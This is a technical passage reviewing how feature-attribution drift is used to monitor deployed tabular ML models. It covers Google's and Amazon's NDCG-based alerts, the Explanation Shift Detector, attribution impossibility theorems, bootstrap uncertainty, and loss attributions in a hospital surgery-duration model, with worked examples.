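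Attributions can also reveal a change in how features occur together. Suppose a fraud model gives a score of 1 to payments that are both foreign and made at night, and 0 to all others. In the source data, 20% of payments are foreign and 20% are made at night, independently, so 4% are both. With a domestic daytime payment as the baseline, each feature gets an attribution of 0.5 for payments that are both and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.02. If half of the foreign payments now happen at night, 10% of payments are both, and each feature's average attribution rises to 0.05. The shares of foreign and night payments are still 20% each, so monitoring each feature's distribution separately would show no change.

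This advantage depends on the model. Taly and Sato point out that in a linear model each feature contributes separately, so a new correlation between features can leave the distribution of every attribution unchanged. This is true of interventional Shapley values but not, in general, of conditional ones.

### A complete failure without attribution drift

Taly and Sato also describe a case where accuracy collapses but the attributions don't change. The correct label is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. In the source data $x_2$ is always 0, so the label always equals $x_1$, and the model predicts $x_1$. In the target data $x_2$ is always 1. The table shows the attributions measured from the source averages.

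| Data | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Correct label | Prediction | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source, half the cases | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Source, half the cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Target, half the cases | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Target, half the cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but the average absolute attribution is 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in both datasets, and the full distributions are also identical. The attributions describe what the model does, which has not changed. The importance of $x_2$ to the correct answer has changed, but the model never learned to use $x_2$.

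This is a covariate shift, but importance weighting cannot correct for it, because no source case has $x_2=1$.

Monitoring the features as well would catch the change. The share of cases with $x_2=1$ rises from 0 to 100%, so the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in the share of any single value, is 1. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives a default alert threshold of 0.3 for each feature. But the alarm would be the same if $x_2$ were an irrelevant order number and accuracy were still 100%. And if nobody had recorded $x_2$, the failure would be a concept shift that neither kind of monitoring could detect.

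The corresponding false-positive example uses the same model with target data that contain only $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The share of cases with $x_1=1$ rises from 50% to 100%, but every prediction is correct. Feature monitoring also gives a false alarm here, because the distance for $x_1$ is 0.5, above the default threshold.

Whether the average absolute attribution also changes depends on the reference value from which attributions are measured. With a reference value of 0, the attribution of $x_1$ is 1 for half of the source cases and 0 for the other half, but 1 for all target cases, so the average rises from 0.5 to 1. With the source average of 0.5 as the reference, the attribution is +0.5 or −0.5 in the source and always +0.5 in the target. The average absolute attribution is then 0.5 in both, so there is no alarm, although half of the attributions have changed sign. A test on the whole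 attribution distribution would detect this difference.

Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both features and attributions. In these two examples, adding feature monitoring catches the failure that attribution monitoring misses, but it does not prevent the false alarm.

### Amazon's ranking score

On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, SageMaker Clarify calculates the attributions, and SageMaker Model Monitor compares them with those from the training data on a regular schedule. The service ranks the features by average absolute attribution and calculates one score for how much the ranking has changed, rather than checking each feature separately. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) explain that they wanted a score that reacts more strongly when a feature that was important in the training data falls in the ranking. They chose normalized discounted cumulative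 gain (NDCG), a common measure of the quality of search results.

Let $a(f)$ be the average absolute attribution of feature $f$ in the source data. List the features as $f_1,\dots,f_m$ in order of their source attributions, and as $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ in order of their target attributions. Then

$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a(f'_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{a(f_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}}.$$

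Both are sums of the source attributions, with less weight for lower positions. The first three weights are 1, 0.631 and 0.5. If the ranking has not changed, the two sums are equal and the score is 1. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates the calculation with an imaginary college admissions model.

| Feature | Source attribution | Target attribution | Source position | Target position |
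| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 | 3 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |

In the target order, the sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.631 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.7155. In the source order, it is 0.70 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.631 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.0405. The score is 0.7155/1.0405 = 0.69, and the service raises an alert for any score below 0.90.

The target attributions affect the score only through how they rank the features. If all three were half their source values, at 0.35, 0.25 and 0.025, the ranking would not change and the score would be exactly 1. This could happen if a fault replaced every feature with its reference value in a random half of the records. The model would then make half of its predictions without any information about the applicant, but the score would still be 1.

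A single feature can also lose most of its influence without causing an alert. If the SAT attribution fell from 0.70 to 0.10 and the other two stayed the same, the SAT score would drop only to second place, behind the grade average, and NDCG would be 0.93. NDCG would fall below the alert threshold of 0.90, to 0.85, only if the SAT score also dropped below class rank. Google's method would measure the fall of 0.60 directly, so it would have made an incident like the one in 2019 easier to catch, unless F1 had dropped far enough in the ranking to cause an NDCG alert as well.

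For some models the alert can never go off. The score is lowest when the source ranking is completely reversed, and if the source attributions are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, that lowest score is 0.95. A feature that once had about as much influence as the others could come to determine almost every prediction, and the score would still be above the threshold.

The ranking score gives a customer one number for the whole model, without a threshold to choose for each feature, and small changes among unimportant features rarely cause an alarm. However, the alert doesn't identify the feature responsible. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* shows sample alerts with scores of 0.76 and 0.73. The alerts specify the label, but an engineer has to consult the full report to find out which attributions changed.

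Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists the same score, NDCG, as the metric for attribution drift and requires training data for the comparison.

### Evidence and computing costs

Nigenda and colleagues argue that attribution drift can give an early signal of falling accuracy, but their case study tests alarms for bias between groups of people instead. With about 2,000 cases, those alarms were almost always correct. Nigenda and colleagues suggest that similar tests could be done for other kinds of drift. The bias result provides little evidence about how often an NDCG below 0.90 coincides with a loss of accuracy.

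The two kinds of alarm also treat small samples differently. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), a paper by the product's developers, explains that a bias alarm accounts for the uncertainty of the estimate with a 95% confidence interval. For attributions, the paper describes only the fixed limit of 0.90. With few cases, two features of similar importance may swap ranks by chance. Such swaps have a limited effect on the score because it depends on the difference between the features' source attributions, but the score doesn't show how likely a change of that size would be without any shift.

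Calculating the attributions takes a lot of computation. With 50 features, an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for more than a quadrillion combinations of known and unknown features, so Clarify uses an approximation called KernelSHAP. In the developers' tests on copies of a small credit dataset, explaining 1,000 cases took 16 minutes and cost $0.13. Explaining 100,000 cases took 13.5 hours on one machine and cost $6.43. Splitting the work between two machines reduced the time to 3 hours and 17 minutes. A busy service would therefore usually monitor only a sample of its predictions.

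In the first few months after Clarify's launch, monitoring accounted for 42% of its jobs. Half of those monitoring jobs tracked attributions and half tracked bias. The lender Zopa used Clarify for a fraud model with several dozen features. The calculations needed so much computing power that Zopa ran them separately from its customer-facing systems.

### What the average leaves out

Google and Amazon both summarise thousands of individual attributions by their average size for each feature. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of summary affects which features seem important. They used one attribution method, SHAP (a widely used implementation of Shapley values), and compared four ways of summarising its results: the average absolute value, the full range, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of cases in which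 a feature is among the three most influential.

One model used US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average absolute attribution, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by the full range of attributions, because a few people had extremely high losses.

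Okeson and colleagues then interviewed seven developers who had experience with such tools. The developers first saw only the usual ranking by average absolute value, then all four rankings. The extra rankings made them less certain about what the model had learned. The researchers considered this an improvement because the developers had been too confident. One developer noticed a group of patients in a health dataset with implausibly low blood pressure, probably because of missing or mistyped values. Several worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in ordinary work.

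The study looked at fixed datasets, but the same problem affects monitoring over time. Suppose a feature contributes 0.20 to every prediction, and a fault removes it for the 5% of customers who live in one country. The average absolute attribution falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, although the model may be useless for those customers. A few extreme cases can also change the average a lot. If a data error raises a feature's attribution from 0.01 to 0.90 for 1% of customers, the average almost doubles, although nothing has changed for the other 99%. Separate averages for each country or customer group would reveal the first problem, but each would be based on fewer cases.

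### The services in late 2026

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* announces the same closure for Clarify on the same date. Existing customers can keep using both products. AWS will keep working on their security and availability but plans no new features.

AWS suggests that customers replace Clarify's attribution monitoring by running the open-source SHAP library on a schedule. Clarify itself uses SHAP, so the attributions need not change much, but each team now has to decide how to compare them and when to raise an alarm.

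For general data monitoring, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends several open-source packages that measure the drift of each feature. By default, one of them raises an alarm when more than 30% of the features have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. These percentages count every feature equally, regardless of how much it affects the model's predictions. In a model with 100 features, losing one important feature, as in the 2019 incident, would stay below both limits. The package with the 5% limit also lets a team list critical features that each trigger an alarm on their own. Attributions from the source data would be a sensible way to choose them.

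Google still offers its monitoring service, but the future of the attribution part is unclear. The instructions for attribution monitoring require Vertex Explainable AI, which calculates the attributions. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. It refers users to the open-source explanation libraries SHAP and LIME. In its description of the newer version of the monitoring service, which is still a preview, Google lists attribution monitoring but doesn't explain what will supply the attributions after the shutdown.

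Microsoft also labels its attribution monitoring a preview and does not recommend preview features for production use.

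## The Explanation Shift Detector on synthetic and census data

The cloud services reduce each feature's attributions to an average or a rank. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) instead compare the full sets of attributions, by training a classifier to predict whether attributions come from the source data or the new data. They developed this method, the Explanation Shift Detector, for tabular data. It has four steps.

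1. Take source cases that the model did not see in training, and calculate every feature's attribution for each of them. Training cases would be a poor comparison, because models often behave differently on cases they have already seen.

2. Calculate the attributions for the new cases with the same model.

3. Train a second classifier to predict, from a case's attributions alone, whether the case comes from the source or the new data. Measure its AUC on cases held out from this training. The AUC is the probability that it scores a random new case above a random source case.

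4. Read an AUC near 0.5 as no change. If the AUC is clearly higher, inspect the second classifier to find the features responsible. For logistic regression, the usual choice in these experiments, this means looking at the coefficients.

Suppose that both features in the first section's linear model, $f = 0.5 + 0.3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, are independent and equal to 0 or 1, and that the share of cases with $x_1=1$ rises from 40% in the source data to 70% in the new data while nothing else changes. Measured from the source average, the attribution of $x_1$ is 0.18 when $x_1=1$ and −0.12 when $x_1=0$. A random new case has a higher $x_1$ attribution than a random source case with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the two are equal with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.65. The second classifier's coefficient for $x_2$ would be close to zero, so an engineer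 would know to look at $x_1$.

With a finite sample, the AUC is rarely exactly 0.5 even if nothing has changed. If the test half contains 1,000 cases from each dataset, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.013, so a value of 0.52 could easily be due to chance. Mougan Navarro, the first author, lists significance tests among the possible improvements to the software.

### Comparing attributions with predictions and inputs

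The first argument for the detector is that, in principle, it detects any change in the predictions. Mougan and colleagues prove that two cases with different predictions must differ in at least one attribution, because a case's attributions add up to its prediction minus the average output. Extending this result to whole datasets requires the average output to stay fixed at its source value. Each prediction is then the sum of its attributions plus a constant, so two datasets with the same joint distribution of attributions must have the same distribution of predictions.

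Attributions can change even when the distribution of predictions does not. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges in the new data, the predictions have the same distribution as before, but the distribution of attributions changes.

| | Source | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Attribution of $x_1$, which is $x_1 - 0.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
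| Attribution of $x_2$, which is $x_2 - 1.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The ranges of each attribution do not overlap, so the detector's AUC would be 1. Mougan and colleagues present this as an advantage over monitoring predictions, and it is one for an engineer who wants to know what drives the model. But in their example the correct answers are still $x_1 + x_2$ plus the same random noise, so the model is as accurate as before, and the detector's strongest possible alarm would be a false alarm about performance. The result also depends on the fixed reference. If the attributions were measured from the new averages, both would run from −0.5 to 0.5 again and the AUC would be 0.5.

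A third argument is that drift in features the model does not use should not cause an alarm, because their attribution is zero. To check this, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on three independent features, only the first two of which affected the answer, and then raised the third by one standard deviation. With 50,000 cases, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test found a difference in the inputs but not in the predictions or the attributions.

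The features in that test were independent. When features are correlated, conditional Shapley values can shift even if no prediction changes. Suppose $f = x_1$ and both features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5 in the source. The conditional attribution is then $x_1 - 0.25x_2$ for $x_1$ and $0.25x_2$ for $x_2$, which the model doesn't use. If $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays the same, the average attribution of $x_2$ rises by 0.25 and that of $x_1$ falls by 0.25. The interventional attribution of $x_2$ would be zero throughout.

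### A changed correlation between features

The best-known experiment appears in a preprint of the paper, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023). It uses two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0 in the source data and 0.2 in the new data. The target is their product, $x_1x_2$, plus a little noise. The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees on the source data, drew 50,000 cases from each dataset and ran a KS test on each feature and each attribution.

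| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p-value for the feature | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| p-value for its attribution | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

Each feature has the same distribution as before, so the tests on single features correctly detect no shift. The attributions change because they depend on both features. If the model has learned the product exactly, its expected output given either feature alone is zero, so the Shapley values split the product equally, with $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = x_1x_2/2$. The average of $x_1x_2$ equals the correlation, so the average attribution is half the correlation and rises from 0 to 0.1.

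The p-values are tiny largely because the sample is large. By the usual large-sample formula, they correspond to KS statistics of about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since each attribution in this example is half the prediction, a KS test on the predictions would have detected the change just as well. The experiment shows that tests on attributions can beat tests on single inputs, but not that they beat tests on predictions. The shift also doesn't harm the model, because the correct answer is the same function of the inputs in both datasets.

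In a second experiment, the target was $x_1x_2 + x_3$, and the researchers raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in steps. At the highest correlation, the detector's coefficients were clearly nonzero for the first two attributions and about zero for the third, so it identified the right features. It also responded more strongly than a classifier trained on the inputs or on the predictions.

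The comparison favors the attributions over the inputs because all the second classifiers were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs but cannot multiply them together. A rise in correlation leaves the average of each input unchanged, so logistic regression on the inputs can barely detect it, whereas the attributions already contain the product. A second classifier that can combine features, such as boosted trees, could also have detected the changed correlation from the inputs.

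### Can attributions reveal changed correlations in a linear model?

Taly and Sato of Google observed that a new correlation can leave the distribution of every attribution in a linear model unchanged. Mougan and colleagues give an example where a linear model's attributions do change. The two claims are compatible because they assume different reference data.

Let $f = ax_1 + bx_2$, with features that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $r$ be their correlation in the reference data that define the attributions. The conditional Shapley value of $x_1$ is

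$$\phi_1 = a x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b x_1 - a x_2).$$

The value for $x_2$ is $bx_2$ minus the same correction, so the two values add up to the prediction. In the example of Mougan and colleagues, $r$ is 0 for the source cases and takes its new value for the new cases. (Some of their intermediate formulas contain small errors, but the conclusion holds.) The attributions therefore change partly because the method of calculating them has changed. If $r$ stays at 0, the correction disappears and $\phi_1$ is $ax_1$ in both datasets, as it is for interventional values.

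The next table uses $a=b=1$ and a correlation that rises from 0 to 0.2.

| Cases and reference data | Standard deviation of each attribution | Correlation between the two attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source cases, source reference | 1.00 | 0 |
| New cases, source reference | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| New cases, new reference | 1.08 | 0.02 |

With the source reference, testing each attribution separately cannot detect anything, as Taly and Sato found, but a joint test can, because the two attributions are now correlated. The standard deviation of the predictions also rises, from 1.41 to 1.55. So a change in predictions guarantees a change in the joint distribution of the attributions, but not necessarily in the distribution of any one of them. A team that charts each feature's attributions separately can miss a change that a chart of the predictions would reveal.

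With the new data as the reference, tests on single attributions also work, but at the cost of hiding changes in the features' averages.

In an intermediate case, the features are already correlated in the source. If $r$ is fixed at 0.4, the first attribution is $1.2x_1 - 0.2x_2$, which depends on both features. When the correlation in the new data rises to 0.8, the standard deviation of this attribution falls from 1.13 to 1.05, so a single test could detect the change without a moving reference.

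The Explanation Shift Detector tests the attributions jointly, but with logistic regression as its second classifier it would miss the change in all of these linear examples. The attributions are spread symmetrically around zero in both datasets, so any weighted sum of them is as likely to be higher for a new case as for a source case, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Detecting changes of this kind would require a more flexible second classifier, whose decisions are harder to trace to particular features.

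### People from unseen groups

Mougan Navarro's thesis reports how the detector and seven other measures behave as a shift grows. In addition to the experiment with rising correlation, he tested the measures on a model that predicts income from US census data. He trained the model only on white people, then added a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The model did not use ethnicity as a feature. The table shows how closely each measure followed the size of the shift, where 1 means it rose in a straight line. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in the predictions that would turn one distribution into the other.

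| Measure | Rising correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Second classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Second classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
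| Amazon's ranking score (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For new groups, the KS test on the inputs scores slightly higher than the detector, although Mougan Navarro claims that the detector finds shifts in the inputs better than any of the other methods. He describes the difference as statistically insignificant. The detector and the Wasserstein distance between predictions both do well in all three columns, but the Wasserstein distance takes much less computation. The main practical reason to prefer the detector is that it also indicates which features are involved.

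The results are clearer for Amazon's score, which followed the shift poorly and often stopped rising while the share of the new group was still growing. Mougan Navarro attributes this to the score's use of rankings.

A high score in this table doesn't mean the signal is strong, because a measure that rises from 0.500 to 0.501 in a straight line would score 1. When half of the new data came from Asian people, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 across 42 combinations of seven types of model and six types of second classifier. The attributions of most people from the new group were therefore hard to distinguish from those in the source.

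The AUC also depended on the model's complexity. The detector found no shift for decision trees of depth one or two, but it did for deeper trees. A measure of the model's behaviour should vary in this way, because a very small tree ignores most of the features in which the groups differ. A test on the inputs would give the same result for every tree.

### From California to the other states

Mougan and colleagues also tested the detector on the census tasks from Folktables. They trained boosted trees on data from California in 2014 and compared the attributions for held-out Californians from that year with those for people across the United States in 2018. For each place, they trained a separate second classifier on half of the cases and measured its AUC on the other half.

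California in 2018 was generally the closest to California in 2014, as expected if four years matter less than a change of state. Puerto Rico usually differed most. When the task was to predict whether someone has a job, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico. When the task was to predict whether someone still lives at last year's address, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for inland states and higher for Puerto Rico.

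To find the features responsible, the researchers trained the second classifier on 1,000 random subsamples of the data for each place. They compared the distribution of each coefficient with its distribution when both sides came from California in 2014. For Puerto Rico, citizenship stood out in both tasks, and military service also stood out in the employment task. Difficulties in hearing or seeing played almost no part in the employment results.

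On the other two tasks, the sources contradict each other. In the 2023 preprint, Mougan and colleagues report that Kansas differed most for predicting income and Puerto Rico for predicting a long commute. In the thesis, the two are reversed. Someone probably swapped the labels in one version. Until it is clear which version is correct, the explanations for these two tasks are of little use.

Even the consistent results do not show how much accuracy the model lost, which its owner would most want to know. The census data contain the correct answers for every state, so the researchers could have checked whether a higher AUC went with a larger loss of accuracy, but they did not report this comparison for these tests. We therefore cannot tell from an AUC of 0.70 for a state how many more mistakes the model made there.

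### No information beyond the inputs and the model

An attribution depends only on a case's inputs, because the model and reference data are fixed. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, the attributions must too. For example, the detector's AUC stays at 0.5 when the two suppliers swap price lists.

The same reasoning limits what the detector can find when the inputs do change. Any classifier on attributions can also be run on inputs by calculating the attributions first. The best possible classifier on inputs is therefore always at least as good at separating source from new cases as the best one on attributions. By the same argument, the best classifier on attributions is at least as good as the best one on predictions, provided that the average output stays fixed.

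Attributions are a useful way to discard information. In the example with irrelevant order numbers, the inputs give an AUC of 1 and the attributions give 0.5, which is the better result for someone who cares about the model. Attributions can also help when the second classifier is simple or the sample is small, as in the experiment with the product of two features. But they add no information about the labels beyond what the inputs already contain. In the factory example, the AUC would be 0.62 whether the model's accuracy had fallen or risen.

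The first version of the work, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), went further and claimed that changes in attributions can indicate lost performance better than changes in inputs or predictions. One of its examples involves concept shift, where the correct answer changes from $x_1^2x_2$ to $x_1x_2^2$ while the inputs stay the same. The attributions differ before and after the shift, but Mougan and colleagues obtained the second set by training a new model on the new labels, which they could have used to measure the old model's error directly.

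By the 2023 preprint, Mougan and colleagues had dropped the stronger claim. They state there that the detector cannot find concept shift without labels, predict a loss of performance, or estimate accuracy without assumptions, which no method can do. They present it instead as a way to study how a shift affects the model's behaviour.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

Another objection is that attributions may mislead even as a description of the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline) and linear (the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's attributions). Shapley values, and therefore SHAP,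 have both properties. The result also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Suppose two credit models use a single feature, income, scaled so that applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model A gives a score equal to income. Model B gives 0.3 to everyone with an income below 0.6 and, above that, 1.6 minus income. Both models have an average score of 0.5 and give 0.8 to an applicant with an income of 0.8, so the attribution of income is 0.3 in both. But if the applicant earned slightly more, model A would raise the score and model B would lower it, and the applicant couldn't tell which would happen from the attribution alone.

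Running the models again at an income of 0.81 settles the question, because A then gives 0.81 and B gives 0.79. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then evaluating it repeatedly to find out. They report that this can outperform many complex attribution methods. Their theorems cover finding out how a model responds near a particular case, identifying features it wrongly relies on, and advising people how to get a different decision.

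The detector only compares the distributions of attributions from two sets of cases. It applies the same calculation to both sets, so if the attributions differ by more than chance would explain, the inputs must differ too. This holds whatever the attributions mean, so the theorems don't invalidate the detector's alarms.

They do limit what an engineer can conclude from an alarm. Larger attributions for income don't imply that the model now responds more strongly to small changes in income. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a hospital model gives the same high risk to patients who are one degree too cold and one degree too warm. If cold patients replace the warm ones, the predictions and attributions stay the same, but a small rise in temperature now lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it. A test on temperature itself would detect the change immediately.

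Mougan Navarro cites these theorems among the known drawbacks of SHAP and leaves open whether distributions of attributions are reliable enough to guide decisions about performance. He also tried LIME, which fits a simple model around each case. It detected shifts about as well as SHAP but took far longer, and its results depend on how the user defines the neighbourhood of a case. He has not tested the approach on images or text, and suggests that simpler monitoring may be enough when a failure would do little harm.

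### Predicting deterioration from bootstrap uncertainty

To estimate performance itself, Mougan Navarro used a different signal, the uncertainty of a model's predictions, in a method he developed with D. S. Nielsen and published in 2023. It applies to models that predict a number, such as a price. The method draws many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and trains a copy of the model on each. For a new case, uncertainty is measured by the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the copies' predictions. If that range is 290,000 to 310,000 euros for one flat and 200,000 to 400,000 for another, the second prediction is ten times as uncertain. The copies' predictions tend to be close together where the training data are plentiful and more spread out where there are few similar cases.

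He used eight public datasets, each with between 517 and 45,730 cases, to test whether this warns of larger errors. He sorted each dataset by one feature, trained the model on the middle third, and then moved a window of 50 cases across the whole range. This created a gradual shift away from the training data in both directions, and he had real labels to check against. He rescaled each warning measure and the model's true squared error to the same average and spread, then recorded the average gap between them. A perfect warning measure would score 0. As a rough guide, two unrelated series that both follow a bell curve would score about 1.13.

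| Model | KS test on inputs | KS test on predictions | Bootstrap uncertainty | Explanation shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Poisson regression | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Decision tree | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

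Bootstrap uncertainty tracked the error best for five of the six model types. Explanation shift did worse than uncertainty for all six, and never better than a plain KS test on the inputs. These results are the most direct evidence in the thesis on whether attribution drift tracks performance, and they count against the 2022 claim.

For trees, gradient boosting and neural networks, the advantage of bootstrap uncertainty over the KS test is small compared with the variation in scores between datasets. For random forests, the KS test was clearly better, at 0.50 against 0.74, although the thesis describes the two as on par. The rescaling also makes the task easier than real monitoring because it removes any difference in level between uncertainty and error. A good score therefore means that uncertainty rises and falls with the error, not that it can be used to tell how large the error is. The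 rescaling also requires the true errors, which a team without labels would not have.

The test also suits uncertainty because the shift always moves away from the training data. If the relationship between inputs and answers changed in the middle of the training range, the copies' predictions would be as close to each other as before. The predictions may also be close to each other but far off if all the copies fit a straight line to a curved relationship.

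Uncertainty alone doesn't show which feature is causing the problem. Mougan Navarro therefore trained another model to predict the uncertainty from the features and calculated Shapley values for that model. He tested this on house prices with three features: living area, basement area and random noise. When he shifted all three by five standard deviations, the Population Stability Index and the KS test flagged all of them, while the Shapley values attributed the uncertainty to the two real features. The result is encouraging, but a shift of five standard deviations is extreme. The Shapley values also explain the uncertainty rather than the error, so they can identify the cause of a drop in performance only if uncertainty and error rise together.

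## A hospital model monitored through attributions of its errors

A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends. When labels arrive this quickly, a monitoring team can attribute a model's errors, and not only its predictions or uncertainty, to its features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020) tried this in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* with a model that predicts how long surgical procedures will take.

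### Attributing the loss

A loss function measures how wrong a single prediction is. For durations, a common choice is the squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$. To attribute the loss, use it in place of the model's output in the Shapley calculation and keep the label $y$ fixed:

$$v(T)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x_T,X_{N\setminus T})-y\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The attributions add up to the model's squared error on a case minus its average squared error if the case's features were replaced with those of random reference cases. An attribution is negative if using the feature reduced the error and positive if using it increased the error.

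Suppose a model predicts that an atrial fibrillation ablation (a heart procedure) will take 200 minutes and that every other procedure will take 100. Ablations make up 10% of the reference data, so the average prediction is 110 minutes. New equipment then cuts the time an ablation takes from 200 minutes to 120.

| For one ablation | Old equipment | New equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual duration | 200 | 120 |
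| Predicted duration | 200 | 200 |
| Attribution of the prediction to "ablation" | +90 | +90 |
| Squared error | 0 | 6,400 |
| Attribution of the squared error to "ablation" | −9,000 | +5,400 |

The attribution of the prediction stays the same, as it always does under a pure concept shift. But the attribution of the loss changes sign when the duration falls below 150 minutes, because the actual time is then closer to the model's prediction for other procedures than to its prediction for this one.

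For a model that adds up separate contributions from independent features, the loss attribution has a simple form. Let $\phi_j$ be the feature's attribution for the prediction, $\mu$ the average prediction and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance of $\phi_j$ in the reference data. Then

$$\phi_j^{\text{loss}}=\phi_j\,\bigl[(\mu-y)+(f(x)-y)\bigr]-\sigma_j^2 .$$

With the old equipment, this gives 90 × (−90 + 0) − 900 = −9,000.

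Because the formula contains the whole prediction $f(x)$, a fault in one feature also affects the loss attributions of the others. Suppose ablations still take 200 minutes, but a fault in a feature that normally contributes almost nothing adds 120 minutes to the prediction. The faulty feature gets a loss attribution of about +3,600. The ablation feature gets 90 × (−90 + 120) − 900 = +1,800, although nothing is wrong with it. A positive value is therefore a reason to investigate a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature caused the problem.

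### The simulated deployment

The data cover about 147,000 procedures from June 2012 to May 2016. The 2,185 features include diagnosis codes, the type of procedure, the room and words from free-text notes. At one point the paper describes the target as the length of the patient's hospital stay. Its preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), describes the data more fully and defines the target as the time the patient spends in the room, which better fits the stated purpose of scheduling surgery.

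Lundberg and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on the first year of data and ran the model on the next three years to simulate deployment. This type of model explained 67% of the variation in durations, compared with 63% for a neural network and 60% for a linear model. To calculate the attributions, they developed TreeExplainer, an algorithm that uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values without evaluating every combination of features. It can also attribute the model's loss to individual features.

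Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software bug. The model's overall error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures, showed no sign of the swap because only a small fraction of procedures used those rooms. If the two rooms accounted for 2% of the total squared error and their error rose by half, the total would rise by only 1%. But in the plot for room 6, the loss attributions clearly moved from negative to positive when the swap began.

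The plots also revealed two unnoticed problems in the data. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the loss attributions for general anaesthesia spiked. At one hospital, a link between two parts of the electronic record had broken, so the system had stopped filling in the type of anaesthesia for some procedures. The overall error also spiked briefly in this period, but Lundberg and colleagues found these spikes hard to distinguish from random variation.

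The other problem was a slow change in ablations. The ablation feature reduced the model's error at first, but it gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error. The hospital had begun to use a balloon catheter that freezes tissue and catheters that measure how firmly they touch the heart wall. Other studies had linked both to shorter procedures. Specialised technologists had also reduced the preparation time.

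To test this trend, the researchers compared ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the deployment with those among the last 60,000 and found a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. They had picked the trend out of 2,185 features, which makes a low p-value more likely to arise by chance. But this p-value is far below the threshold of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ set by a Bonferroni correction for that many features, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

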